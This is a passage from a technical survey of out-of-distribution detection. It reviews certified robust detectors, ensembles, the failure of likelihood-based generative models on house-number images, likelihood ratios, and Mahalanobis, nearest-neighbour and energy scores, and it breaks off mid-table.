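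The theorem concerns inputs far along a ray, but pixel values are bounded, usually between 0 and 1, and a ray soon leaves that range. A photograph of an unknown object lies well inside it, so the theorem does not show that a ReLU network will be overconfident about the photograph. For example, it has no bearing on a cat-and-dog classifier's confidence on the airplane image from Section 1.

Hein and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which they multiplied images of random noise by the smallest α that made a network 99.9% confident, typically about 8 for CIFAR-10, and then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. Ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the clipped images on each of four datasets. Clipping moves an image off the ray, so this result does not follow from the theorem. The clipped images are also peculiar, because multiplying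 uniform noise by 8 and clipping it turns about seven-eighths of the pixel values into 1s.

Hein and colleagues regard low confidence far from the training data as a minimal requirement for any classifier. That is reasonable when distant inputs are of a new kind, but the pair (1, 1000) from Section 1 is a counterexample.

### Training for low confidence, with and without proof

One response is to train the network to give low confidence on inputs outside its task. Hein and colleagues mixed noise images into the training data and penalised high confidence on them. This worked on similar noise, but an adversary could still alter a noise image slightly until the network classified it with high confidence. Their second method, ACET, searches for such alterations during training and penalises the highest confidence it finds. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC against this adversarial noise rose from 0.035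 with ordinary training to 0.999 with ACET, with no loss of accuracy. The AUROC against CIFAR-100 photographs stayed at about 0.85.

An adversary can also change an OOD photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier is more confident on it than on most ID images. A detector that withstands one such attack may still fail against a stronger one. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained with ACET by changing each pixel value in photographs of house numbers by at most 0.01. The network's AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.046.

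This is the argument for provable bounds, and Meinke and Hein had published the first ones for neural networks in 2019. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), fits two simple density models, p_in to the training images and p_out to a large collection of other images. With K classes, it replaces the network's probability p_net for each class by

p(class | x) = (p_net(class | x) · p_in(x) + p_out(x)/K) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x))

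which is a weighted average of the network's answer and an even split. Both density models are sums of bell curves, and CCU makes the curves in p_out wider than those in p_in. Far from the data the wider curves dominate, so the answer must approach the even split.

For example, let p_in be a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and p_out one with standard deviation 2, both centred on zero, and suppose the network assigns 100% probability to one of two classes everywhere. CCU then assigns that class a probability of 83% at the centre and only 50.2% at a distance of 4. Because the formulas are simple, Meinke and Hein can calculate an upper limit on the confidence throughout a ball around any chosen input. However, bell curves describe photographs only crudely, and the limit is too high to be useful near real images.

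Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, obtained bounds on confidence for inputs closer to real images. They calculated lower and upper limits for every activation, layer by layer, from the range of values each pixel may take. Training then lowered the resulting upper limit on confidence around OOD examples. These limits become loose in deep networks, which restricted the method to shallow ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues considered the loss of accuracy small, but Meinke and colleagues later retrained such networks and got about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95% for an ordinary network.

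Meinke and colleagues avoided most of this loss by calculating the limits for a separate small network, which only estimates the probability that an input is ID. Their system, ProoD, uses that estimate to weight the classifier's answer against an even split. If the estimate cannot exceed u anywhere in a small region, the confidence there cannot exceed

1/K + (1 − 1/K) · u

however the classifier behaves. With ten classes and u = 0.2, the limit is 28%. The classifier itself can be any deep network, and ProoD reached an accuracy of 94.99% on CIFAR-10, against 95.01% for the ordinary network. A constraint on the small network's last layer also makes the confidence fall towards an even split far from the data, which removes the problem that Hein and colleagues had identified.

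ProoD's AUROC against house numbers was 0.983 without an attack. If an adversary may change each pixel value by up to 0.01, the proof guarantees only that the AUROC is at least 0.533, but an attack reduced the ordinary network's AUROC to 0.003. The bounds have to be calculated for particular images, so they give no guarantee for a new source whose images get a high u. They also do not cover ID images that an adversary has altered. No method tested, including ProoD, could guarantee a useful FPR95.

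In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) trained detectors whose AUROC under attack averaged about 7 percentage points higher than that of the next best method. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) reports that detectors that alter the input, such as ODIN and PRO, resist attacks in one direction but remain vulnerable in the other.

### Ensembles and Bayesian uncertainty

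A single network can be confident because the data support its answer, or because training happened to settle on one of many solutions that fit the data equally well. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, addressed this by training several networks, typically five, on the same data. Each starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of their probabilities. (They also recommend training on slightly altered examples, but treat this as optional.)

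An ensemble helps separate two kinds of uncertainty. Data noise is the ambiguity that Chow's rule deals with, as in the blurred photograph from Section 1. Model uncertainty arises because the training data do not determine which network is right, and more relevant examples would reduce it. Suppose four networks each assign "cat" a probability of 50% for the blurred photograph. For an airplane, two assign it 99% and two assign it 1%. The average is 50% in both cases, so the ensemble's MSP is the same, but the networks disagree only about the airplane. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measure disagreement by how far each network's probabilities are from the average.

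Bayesian neural networks pursue the same idea more formally. They start with a probability distribution over possible weights, update it with the training data and average the predictions of all the networks that remain plausible. Researchers approximate this calculation because doing it exactly is infeasible for networks of realistic size. A popular approximation, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same input through a network several times, randomly switching off some of its units each time. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that even an exact Bayesian average may be unreliable on data from a new source, since its assumptions may be wrong.

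In 2017, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell trained an ensemble of networks and a Monte Carlo dropout network on handwritten digits, then showed them letters. The ensemble's predictions for the letters became less certain as it gained networks, much faster than the dropout network's did as more random passes were averaged. The dropout network remained very confident about some letters. The ensemble's members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1.

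Meinke and Hein's comparison was less favourable. Their ensembles of five networks had the following AUROCs:

| Training data | OOD inputs | Single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.954 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.882 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.958 | 0.903 |
| CIFAR-100 | Uniform noise | 0.933 | 0.366 |

Monte Carlo dropout did worse than the single network in all of these tests, but it ran on an older type of network, so the comparison is less direct. Both the ensemble and dropout were vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Meinke and Hein started from noise images and searched for nearby versions that scored as more familiar than the median CIFAR-10 test image. They succeeded every time against the ensemble and 90.5% of the time against dropout.

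The ReLU theorem implies that each member of an ensemble becomes almost certain of some class far along a ray, so the average probability of a class approaches the share of members that choose it. If three of five networks choose "cat", the ensemble's confidence tends to 60%, but if all five do, it tends to 100%, just as for a single network. Networks trained on the same examples may well make the same choice, especially if nothing in training led them to learn the feature that would distinguish the new input.

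According to Meinke and colleagues, some Bayesian networks are proven to have low confidence far from the training data, but they lack protection against small adversarial changes. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) combines Bayesian learning with a training term that lowers confidence on OOD examples. Li and colleagues doubt that better uncertainty estimates can solve the problem, because uncertainty about an input's label doesn't measure whether the input is unlike the training data.

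## Density models that rate unfamiliar data as more likely, 1994 to 2025

A classifier learns which label goes with an input, but a density model learns how common such inputs are, which seems much closer to the question of whether an input is familiar. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, was looking for a way to show that a network would stay reliable in routine use, with the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines as the test case. Bishop's proposal was to fit a density model p(x) to the training inputs, without using their labels, and to reject any input for which

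p(x) < λ

If the data follow a standard normal distribution and λ is set to accept 95% of them, the rule accepts numbers between −1.96 and 1.96 and rejects both tails. It would also reject the input at 10 from Section 2, which Chow's rule accepts with near certainty.

For a long time nobody could fit a good enough density to the thousands of pixel values in an image. Deep generative models made this possible, and three kinds matter here:

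- Autoregressive models, such as PixelCNN, predict the pixel values one at a time, each from the values before it. The log density of the image is the sum of the log probabilities of these predictions.
- Flows, such as Glow, use an invertible function f to turn the image into a vector that should follow a standard bell curve in every dimension. Then log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|, where p_z is the bell-curve density and the last term, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x.
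- Variational autoencoders compress the image into a short random code and rebuild it from the code. They give only an approximation to log p(x).

All three learn by raising the average log density of the training images. An input's likelihood is the density that a model assigns to it.

### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles. They compared the likelihoods the model gave to CIFAR-10 test images and to photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They also compared Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing, with the handwritten digits of MNIST, using a model trained on Fashion-MNIST. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values,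 so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Training data | Test images from the same dataset | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

In both cases, the models gave the unfamiliar images the higher likelihood. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension is about 3,300 bits per image. A typical house-number image therefore has a density about 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test image. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, measured an AUROC of 0.083 for Glow on this pair, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

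PixelCNN, a variational autoencoder and an average over five Glow models gave the same result. Stopping training early would not have helped, because house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces also gave house numbers higher likelihoods than faces. One trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to house numbers and, by a smaller margin, to both CIFAR datasets than to ImageNet images. Blank images had the highest likelihood of all. Under the CIFAR-10 model, a uniform grey square scored 0.589 bits per dimension (lower means more likely), and random noise scored 15.773.

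The effect disappears when the training and test datasets are swapped. A model trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than house numbers, and a model trained on digits gives clothing a lower likelihood than digits.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain this asymmetry by variance. If two datasets have the same mean, and the pixel values vary independently, then approximately

average log p (OOD) − average log p (training) ≈ ½ · Σ_d h_d · (σ²_OOD,d − σ²_train,d)

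where σ²_d is the variance of pixel value d and h_d is the curvature of log p in that direction at the mean. At a peak the curvature is negative, so data with a smaller variance than the training data get a higher likelihood. House numbers have nearly the same mean as CIFAR-10 images and a smaller variance in all three colour channels. Exchange the two datasets and the sign flips. The formula also predicts that moving pixel values towards mid-grey should raise the likelihood of any image, and it did for both datasets.

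This is a crude approximation because it describes the whole density by its curvature at one point. Nalisnick and colleagues showed that, for a simplified Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, the approximation predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers whatever the network's weights. When they trained the simplified model, it did give house numbers the higher likelihood.

### Why the region of highest density is nearly empty

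Something similar happens even with a perfect model. Suppose that each input consists of 3,072 independent numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the model has exactly this density:

log p(x) = −(3,072/2) · log 2π − ‖x‖²/2

Here ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared values, which averages 3,072 for ID inputs. For OOD inputs with the same mean but a variance of 0.25, the sum averages 768, so their log density is higher by (3,072 − 768)/2 = 1,152 nats on average. (A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The log density of ID inputs has a standard deviation of only 39 nats, so the model rates practically every OOD input as more likely than every ID input. Better training could not help, because the model already matches the ID distribution exactly.

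The OOD inputs lie where the density is highest, yet the training source almost never produces an input there. Nearly all ID inputs fall in a thin shell about 55.4 (the square root of 3,072) from the centre, and a typical OOD input is half as far out. A ball with half the radius has 2^−3,072 of the volume, or about e^−2,129. The density at its surface is e^1,152 times higher than in the shell, but this offsets only part of the difference in volume, so the ball holds about e^−977 of the probability.

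The shell is an example of a typical set, the set of inputs whose log density is close to the average. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), the detector flags inputs whose likelihood is unusual in either direction. For a batch of N inputs, the typical set contains those batches for which

| H + (1/N) · Σ_n log p(x_n) | ≤ ε

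where H is the entropy, or minus the average log density of the training source, and ε is a tolerance. In the example above, such a test would catch the inputs with a variance of 0.25 easily. Nalisnick and colleagues report that their version detected the OOD data in several of the difficult cases from their earlier paper.

Testing inputs in batches makes the test much more sensitive. If the OOD variance were 0.98 instead of 0.25, the log density would be only 31 nats too high on average, less than one standard deviation for a single input. Over a batch of 25 inputs, the standard deviation of the average falls to about 8 nats, so the same shift is almost four standard deviations. But as Serrà and colleagues point out, all the inputs in a batch must come from the same source. Batch testing may therefore suit a hospital checking a new scanner, but not a classifier that has to accept or reject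 each image on its own.

Li and colleagues object that typicality also depends on which property of the input the test checks. An input made of 3,072 ones has exactly the average log density, so it passes the test above at any tolerance. But its values average 1, which is 55 standard deviations from the expected average of 0. The centre has an ordinary average, though its distance is very unusual.

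### How density depends on coordinates

Density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes when someone describes the same inputs in different coordinates. If an invertible function f gives the new coordinates, then

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

An input in the Gaussian example can also be described by its distance r from the centre and a set of angles. The density then contains the factor r^3,071 · exp(−r²/2), which is zero at the centre and highest at r ≈ 55.4. Judged by density, the centre changes from the most familiar point to the least familiar, although the data are the same.

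Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that this undermines the threshold rule in principle. An invertible change of coordinates preserves all the information about an input, so with unlimited data and a perfect model it should not affect whether the input counts as an anomaly. They prove that it can have almost any effect:

- Some coordinates make the density the same everywhere, so neither a threshold nor a typicality test can separate any two inputs.
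- For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there are coordinates in which the density equals that score.
- With two or more dimensions, there are coordinates that exchange the densities of any two chosen inputs and leave the overall distribution exactly as it was.

The third result means that it doesn't help to require, as flows do, that the data follow a standard bell curve in the new coordinates.

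They also give an example with ordinary colour values. Nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of black, spread evenly over a cube of colour values with sides of 10 units. About one pixel in 1,000 is white, within a cube with sides of 1 unit, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, within another cube of that size. (The paper prints the white share as 1001⁻³, but its densities require 1/1001.) The black pixels are 1,000 times as common as the white ones but fill 1,000 times the volume, so both have the same density. A density threshold therefore flags only the dark grey pixels, which are hard to see, whereas a person would pick out the white ones.

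These results show that bad coordinates exist, but it takes experiments like those with the house numbers to show that raw pixel values are an example. The proofs also apply only to continuous inputs, because renaming the members of a finite set leaves the probability of each unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge this, but note that someone still has to decide which inputs count as the same, for example when dividing text into words or parts of words.

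### What a density model leaves out

The formula in Section 1 for the probability that an input is OOD depends on a ratio, p(x | OOD) / p(x), and a density model supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues make this their main objection to likelihood as a detector. The ratio does not depend on coordinates, since a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. In the Gaussian example its logarithm is

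3,072 · log 2 − 1.5 · ‖x‖²

or about +977 for a typical OOD input and −2,479 for a typical ID input. The ratio therefore separates almost perfectly the inputs that likelihood alone ranks in reverse.

In an example from Li and colleagues, ID data comes from a normal distribution centred on 0 and OOD data from one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring inputs by the true ID density gives an AUROC of 0.855. Shifting the model's centre to the left worsens its fit to the ID data but raises the AUROC towards 0.921, the best any score can achieve. This happens because a model centred far to the left ranks lower values as more likely, which here matches the ranking by the ratio of the ID density to the OOD density. If the OOD data were centred on −2 instead, the same model would have an AUROC of 0.079, and the ID data provides no evidence about which case applies.

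Bishop's rule is equivalent to using the ratio with a constant numerator, as Le Lan and Dinh note, so it assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the whole input space. Images of uniform random noise fit this assumption, unlike images of house numbers, and in tests by Serrà and colleagues likelihood alone separated the noise perfectly from CIFAR-10.

### Supplying the missing term

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a second density model in place of the unknown p(x | OOD). They assume that an input has a background part and a meaningful part that are independent of each other. The method has three steps:

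1. Train a density model p_θ on the ID data.
2. Train a background model p_θ0 of the same design on damaged copies of the data, in which a random 10% to 20% of the values have changed. This should destroy the meaningful patterns but keep the general statistics.
3. Score each input by LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ0(x), where higher means more familiar.

If both models assign the background the same density, that density cancels in their ratio, and only the meaningful part of the image affects the score. In Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, the background is the black area around the object. The likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels, and images of digits have more black pixels than images of clothes. The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 on this pair, and from 0.095 to 0.930 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers.

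Ren and colleagues also built a more realistic test from the DNA of bacteria. The training data were 250-letter fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the OOD fragments came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. Likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.626, partly because it depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, which varies a lot among bacteria. The ratio had the best result in the comparison, 0.755, against 0.634 for the MSP and 0.695 for an ensemble of 20 classifiers. It still ranked about a quarter of the pairs of training-class and OOD fragments in the wrong order. The gain also relied on some OOD data, because the researchers chose the settings using bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. In the image tests, they chose them using other OOD images.

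Serrà and colleagues did not use a second trained model. They suspected that likelihood mostly measures how simple an image is. To test this, they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels, and the likelihood rose as the blocks grew. They then compressed images from many datasets with lossless formats such as PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed size was below −0.9, so a detector using file size alone would give almost the same results as one using likelihood.

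Their score subtracts this effect:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where both terms are in bits per dimension, L is the compressed size, and a higher S means less familiar. Suppose a photograph of a horse takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 5 under the compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.6. The house number has the higher likelihood, but its S is −0.2 and that of the horse is −1.5, so S correctly ranks the horse as more familiar. Since a compressor implicitly assigns each image a probability of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, S is also a likelihood ratio, with the compressor as a general model of all images.

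These are the AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10:

| OOD inputs | Glow, likelihood | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
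| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The last row is a check, because CIFAR-10 test images are ID and should score about 0.5. Serrà and colleagues used the model's own training images as the ID group, and Glow apparently fits these somewhat better than new images from the same source. The 0.736 for CIFAR-100 is therefore best compared with the 0.618 in the last row, not with 0.5. With PixelCNN++, S barely separates CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. The correction removes the effect of simplicity, which accounts for most of what distinguishes house numbers, but images of similar complexity that differ mainly in what they show remain hard to tell apart.

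### Four accounts of the failure

Variance, black backgrounds and file size are low-level properties of an image. In 2020 Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson attributed the failure of flows to their architecture, which, as Li and colleagues summarise it, leads flows to model correlations between pixels rather than the content of the image. Flows usually consist of coupling layers, which rescale and shift some of the values by amounts computed from the rest. Such a network can raise the likelihood of photographs by predicting pixels from their neighbours, and this also raises the likelihood of photographs of other subjects. The finding about the simplified Glow fits this account, since the model rates house numbers as more likely for all possible weights and so can't have learned to do this from animals and vehicles.

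Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) treated what any score can guarantee and what went wrong with the house numbers as separate questions. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) restate the 2021 theorem on the first question in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*. If a score is computed from a single input and different inputs can share the same score, there is another source whose scores have exactly the same distribution as those of the training source, so the score cannot be used to tell the two sources apart. In the Gaussian example, removing every minus sign from ID inputs produces inputs whose values are all positive, which practically never happens in the training data, but leaves their distance from the centre, and so their density, unchanged. Likelihood has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on these inputs, and a typicality test also fails, however large the batch.

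Zhang and colleagues argue that models trained on CIFAR-10 rate house numbers as more likely because of errors in the fitted models. They assume that the two sources share no images, so a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give house numbers a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight random noise in the pixels makes the two sources overlap, and that even a perfect model's densities depend on the choice of coordinates.

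Both points are correct, but model error seems to explain the house numbers better. If the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level, and a house number differs from the nearest possible CIFAR-10 photograph by 20 levels at every pixel value, the noise lowers its log density by 200 nats per value, or about 614,000 nats in total. The fitted Glow model favoured house numbers by some 2,300 nats. A perfect model would give the house number some density, but far too little to cause the observed result. Coordinates matter more where the two sources overlap.

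A fourth account, *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood Out-of-Distribution Detection Paradox* (Kamkari and colleagues, 2024), starts from the fact that a model of CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers, even though it gives them a high density. This is possible if the region around them is so thin that it holds almost no probability. For example, a region 100 times thinner than the rest in each of 100 directions has 10^−200 of the volume, so if it holds 10^−50 of the probability, its density is 10^150 times higher. Kamkari and colleagues therefore estimate the local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which an image can vary and remain plausible under the model. They flag an input if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its local dimension is low. This is compatible with the account by Kirichenko and colleagues, which concerns why a model puts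 a thin region of high density there.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which produce some of the best artificial images, learn to remove noise from images. They generate a new one by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. A common way to build a detector from such a model is to add noise to the test image, let the model remove it, and measure the distance between the original x and the result r(x):

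‖x − r(x)‖

Like the reconstruction methods of Section 2, this approach relies on the expectation that a network redraws familiar images more accurately than unfamiliar ones. Other detectors mask part of the image and have the model fill it in, or follow the image through the steps of noise removal.

Li and colleagues tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet, scoring each input by the model's training loss, which approximates a bound on the likelihood. The score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, but failed badly on a collection of textures. The model often rebuilt the textures accurately from noisy versions, although it had never trained on them. The ability to remove noise apparently also carries over to unfamiliar images. The experiment covers only one model and one score, so other diffusion detectors could still do better.

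Jaziri and colleagues propose DISC, which replaces the single score with a list of numbers. These compare the image with its reconstruction at several noise levels and by several measures, including structure and perceived similarity. They developed DISC because three popular detectors gave overlapping scores on CIFAR-10 to quite different OOD inputs, such as butterflies and altered CIFAR-10 images, so a user could not tell which kind a detector had flagged. They report that DISC matches or exceeds the leading detectors and can also classify the kind of shift. However, the list leaves out much of the image, so the construction behind the 2021 theorem still yields a source of OOD data that DISC cannot detect, although that source must match the training data in more respects.

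### When a better fit detects worse

Li and colleagues trained flows of various sizes on celebrity faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows with the lowest likelihood on faces were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point the AUROC fell as the likelihood improved. If model error causes the failures, one might instead expect better density models to be better detectors.

One reason may be that a density model also records differences that are irrelevant to the user. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, and so are the breeds within each species, an accurate model gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed. A detector based on likelihood would then rate every dog as much less familiar than any cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect horses. A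 model that only recorded "dog" and "cat" would be less detailed but more useful, though choosing the right level of detail requires knowing what the detector is for.

In their other experiment, they fitted a density to the features of an ImageNet classifier instead of to pixels, using one bell curve per class, the model behind a popular feature-distance detector. They then gradually replaced the measured covariance of the features with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. As they did so, the AUROC against images of new classes steadily improved, even though the fit to ImageNet steadily worsened. The measured covariance gives the most weight to directions in which ImageNet features hardly vary, but new classes may differ in other directions.

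## Feature distance and energy scores, 2018 to 2026

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced a bell-curve detector that can be added to any softmax classifier after training. Section 4 ends with Li and colleagues' modified version of this detector.

### Distance from the class means

The basic version has three steps:

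1. Run the training images through the network and average the features φ(x) of each class c to get its mean μ_c.
2. Subtract from each image's features the mean of its class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from these differences for all classes together. The matrix records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.
3. Score a new image by its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, with a minus sign so that higher means more familiar:

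M(x) = −min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The inverse covariance matrix scales the distance so that it is measured in standard deviations. If the features have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a deviation of 2 units adds 1 to the squared distance in the first direction and 16 in the second. Estimating a separate matrix for each class would take more images than many datasets have. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and a common type of network used on it has 512 features, so a matrix estimated from a single class has no inverse.

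Lee and colleagues justify the bell curves by a link with the softmax. If each class follows a bell curve with covariance Σ, the log density of class c is, up to a constant,

−½ φᵀΣ⁻¹φ + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹φ − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so the softmax cancels it. The rest is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is the form of a logit. Features that follow a bell curve in each class therefore lead to a softmax classifier, but a network with a softmax classifier need not have such features. Lee and colleagues say only that a trained network's features "might" have this shape. The Mahalanobis distance includes the cancelled term, which doesn't affect classification but helps detection because it falls without limit as the features move away from all the classes.

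Lee and colleagues added two refinements. One changes the pixels slightly, as ODIN does, but in the direction that raises M. The other computes a distance at several layers of the network and takes a weighted sum. They tested each with a network trained on CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers as OOD inputs:

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 0.967 |
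| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 45.5% | 0.939 |
| Mahalanobis with changed pixels | 7.7% | 0.983 |
| Mahalanobis at several layers | 8.6% | 0.984 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 3.6% | 0.991 |

The distance alone beat the MSP but not ODIN. The best result also relied on OOD data, since the researchers used 1,000 images of house numbers to choose the settings. When they used adversarially altered CIFAR-10 images instead, the FPR95 was 24.2%.

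### Correcting for shared directions and for length

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* that Mahalanobis distance often fails on near-OOD inputs because it includes too many uninformative directions. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images differed from CIFAR-100 images in the 120 directions of greatest variance and hardly at all in the rest, but the rest made up much of the total distance.

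Suppose an OOD input lies five standard deviations from the nearest class mean in one direction and is ordinary in 500 others. The unusual direction adds 25 to the squared distance. But the sum over the other 500 has a standard deviation of about 32 among ID inputs, which hides the difference. Ren and colleagues therefore subtract a background distance:

RMD_c(x) = MD_c(x) − MD_0(x)

where MD_c is the squared distance to the mean of class c, and MD_0 is the squared distance to a single bell curve fitted to all the training features regardless of class. In the 500 ordinary directions the two curves nearly coincide, so their contributions cancel. This is a likelihood ratio, like the one that used a background model of pixels in Section 4.

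The relative distance raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 0.749 to 0.810, only slightly above the MSP's 0.801. On the bacterial DNA from Section 4, it raised the AUROC from 0.531 to 0.690. The gain mostly disappeared when Ren and colleagues fine-tuned large pretrained networks on the ID data. With a vision transformer (ViT), an image network built on the design behind language models, the plain distance reached 0.944 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and the relative distance reached 0.931. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative directions. Li and colleagues' result with the identity matrix fits this explanation.

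Another fault comes from the lengths of the feature vectors. If a class's feature vectors followed a bell curve in 1,000 dimensions, nearly all of them would have about the same length, just as the Gaussian inputs in Section 4 fall in a thin shell. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that the lengths vary far more than this in many networks, both within and between classes. In one such network, images with long feature vectors got large distances and images with short ones got small distances, whether or not they were ID. The detector therefore accepted OOD images with short feature vectors.

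To fix this, they divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. If a class mean has length 10, a real image whose features point in the same direction but are twice as long lies 10 units away, and a blank image whose features are all close to zero is about as far away. After normalisation, the real image lies close to the class mean, but the blank image does only if its features point in nearly the same direction.

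Müller and Hein compared the two versions on 44 ImageNet networks, each with five OOD datasets. Normalisation lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% and helped in all but three networks, two of which already had feature vectors of fairly uniform length. *In or Out?* (2023) had reported that Mahalanobis detectors accepted noise and plain single-colour images. Normalisation fixed this weakness in three networks that had failed 5, 10 and 14 of 17 such tests, and they then failed none.

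Normalisation discards the feature magnitude that several methods in Section 2 use to recognise unknown inputs. This loss seems acceptable for a post-hoc detector, because Müller and Hein find that in some networks OOD inputs do not have shorter feature vectors than in-distribution inputs.

### Nearest neighbours

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), Sun, Ming and colleagues dropped the assumption that features follow bell curves, after a statistical test rejected it for their network. They normalised the feature vectors and scored a new image by the distance from its vector to the k-th nearest training vector, with k set to 50 for CIFAR-10. The method requires storing the training set's features, but fast search keeps the delay to milliseconds.

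On the same CIFAR-10 network, the two distances had the following FPR95s:

| OOD images | Mahalanobis (not normalised) | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| Scenes (LSUN, cropped) | 67.7% | 18.5% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Textures | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| Places | 83.5% | 47.8% |
| Average | 37.9% | 29.1% |

The Mahalanobis distance did better than nearest neighbours on three of the five datasets but worse on average, because it failed badly on the other two. Nearest neighbours are therefore the safer choice here for someone who doesn't know which kind of OOD input to expect.

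Both distances worked better with contrastive training, which teaches a network to give images similar features if they belong to the same class and dissimilar features if they don't. The average FPR95 fell to 11.1% for nearest neighbours and 16.5% for a Mahalanobis detector on the same features. However, no distance can detect a difference that the features do not record, as with the dogs in Section 1.

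### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, looked for the missing information in the logits. The energy is minus the log of the softmax's denominator, the sum of the exponentials of the logits f_i:

E(x) = −log Σ_i exp(f_i(x))

A lower energy counts as more familiar. To connect energy with density, Liu and colleagues treat the exponential of each logit as an unnormalised density for the input and the label together:

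p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total probability equal one. Dividing p(x, y) by its sum over all labels gives back the softmax, so the assumption is consistent with the classifier. The sum itself is the density of the input, which gives

log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z

Nobody can compute Z for a realistic network, but it is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by energy would rank them by this density. The MSP satisfies

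log MSP(x) = f_max(x) + E(x)

where f_max is the highest logit. Taking the MSP instead of the energy thus adds the top logit back, which removes whatever all the logits have in common. With three classes, for example:

| Logits | Softmax probabilities | Energy |
|---|---|---|
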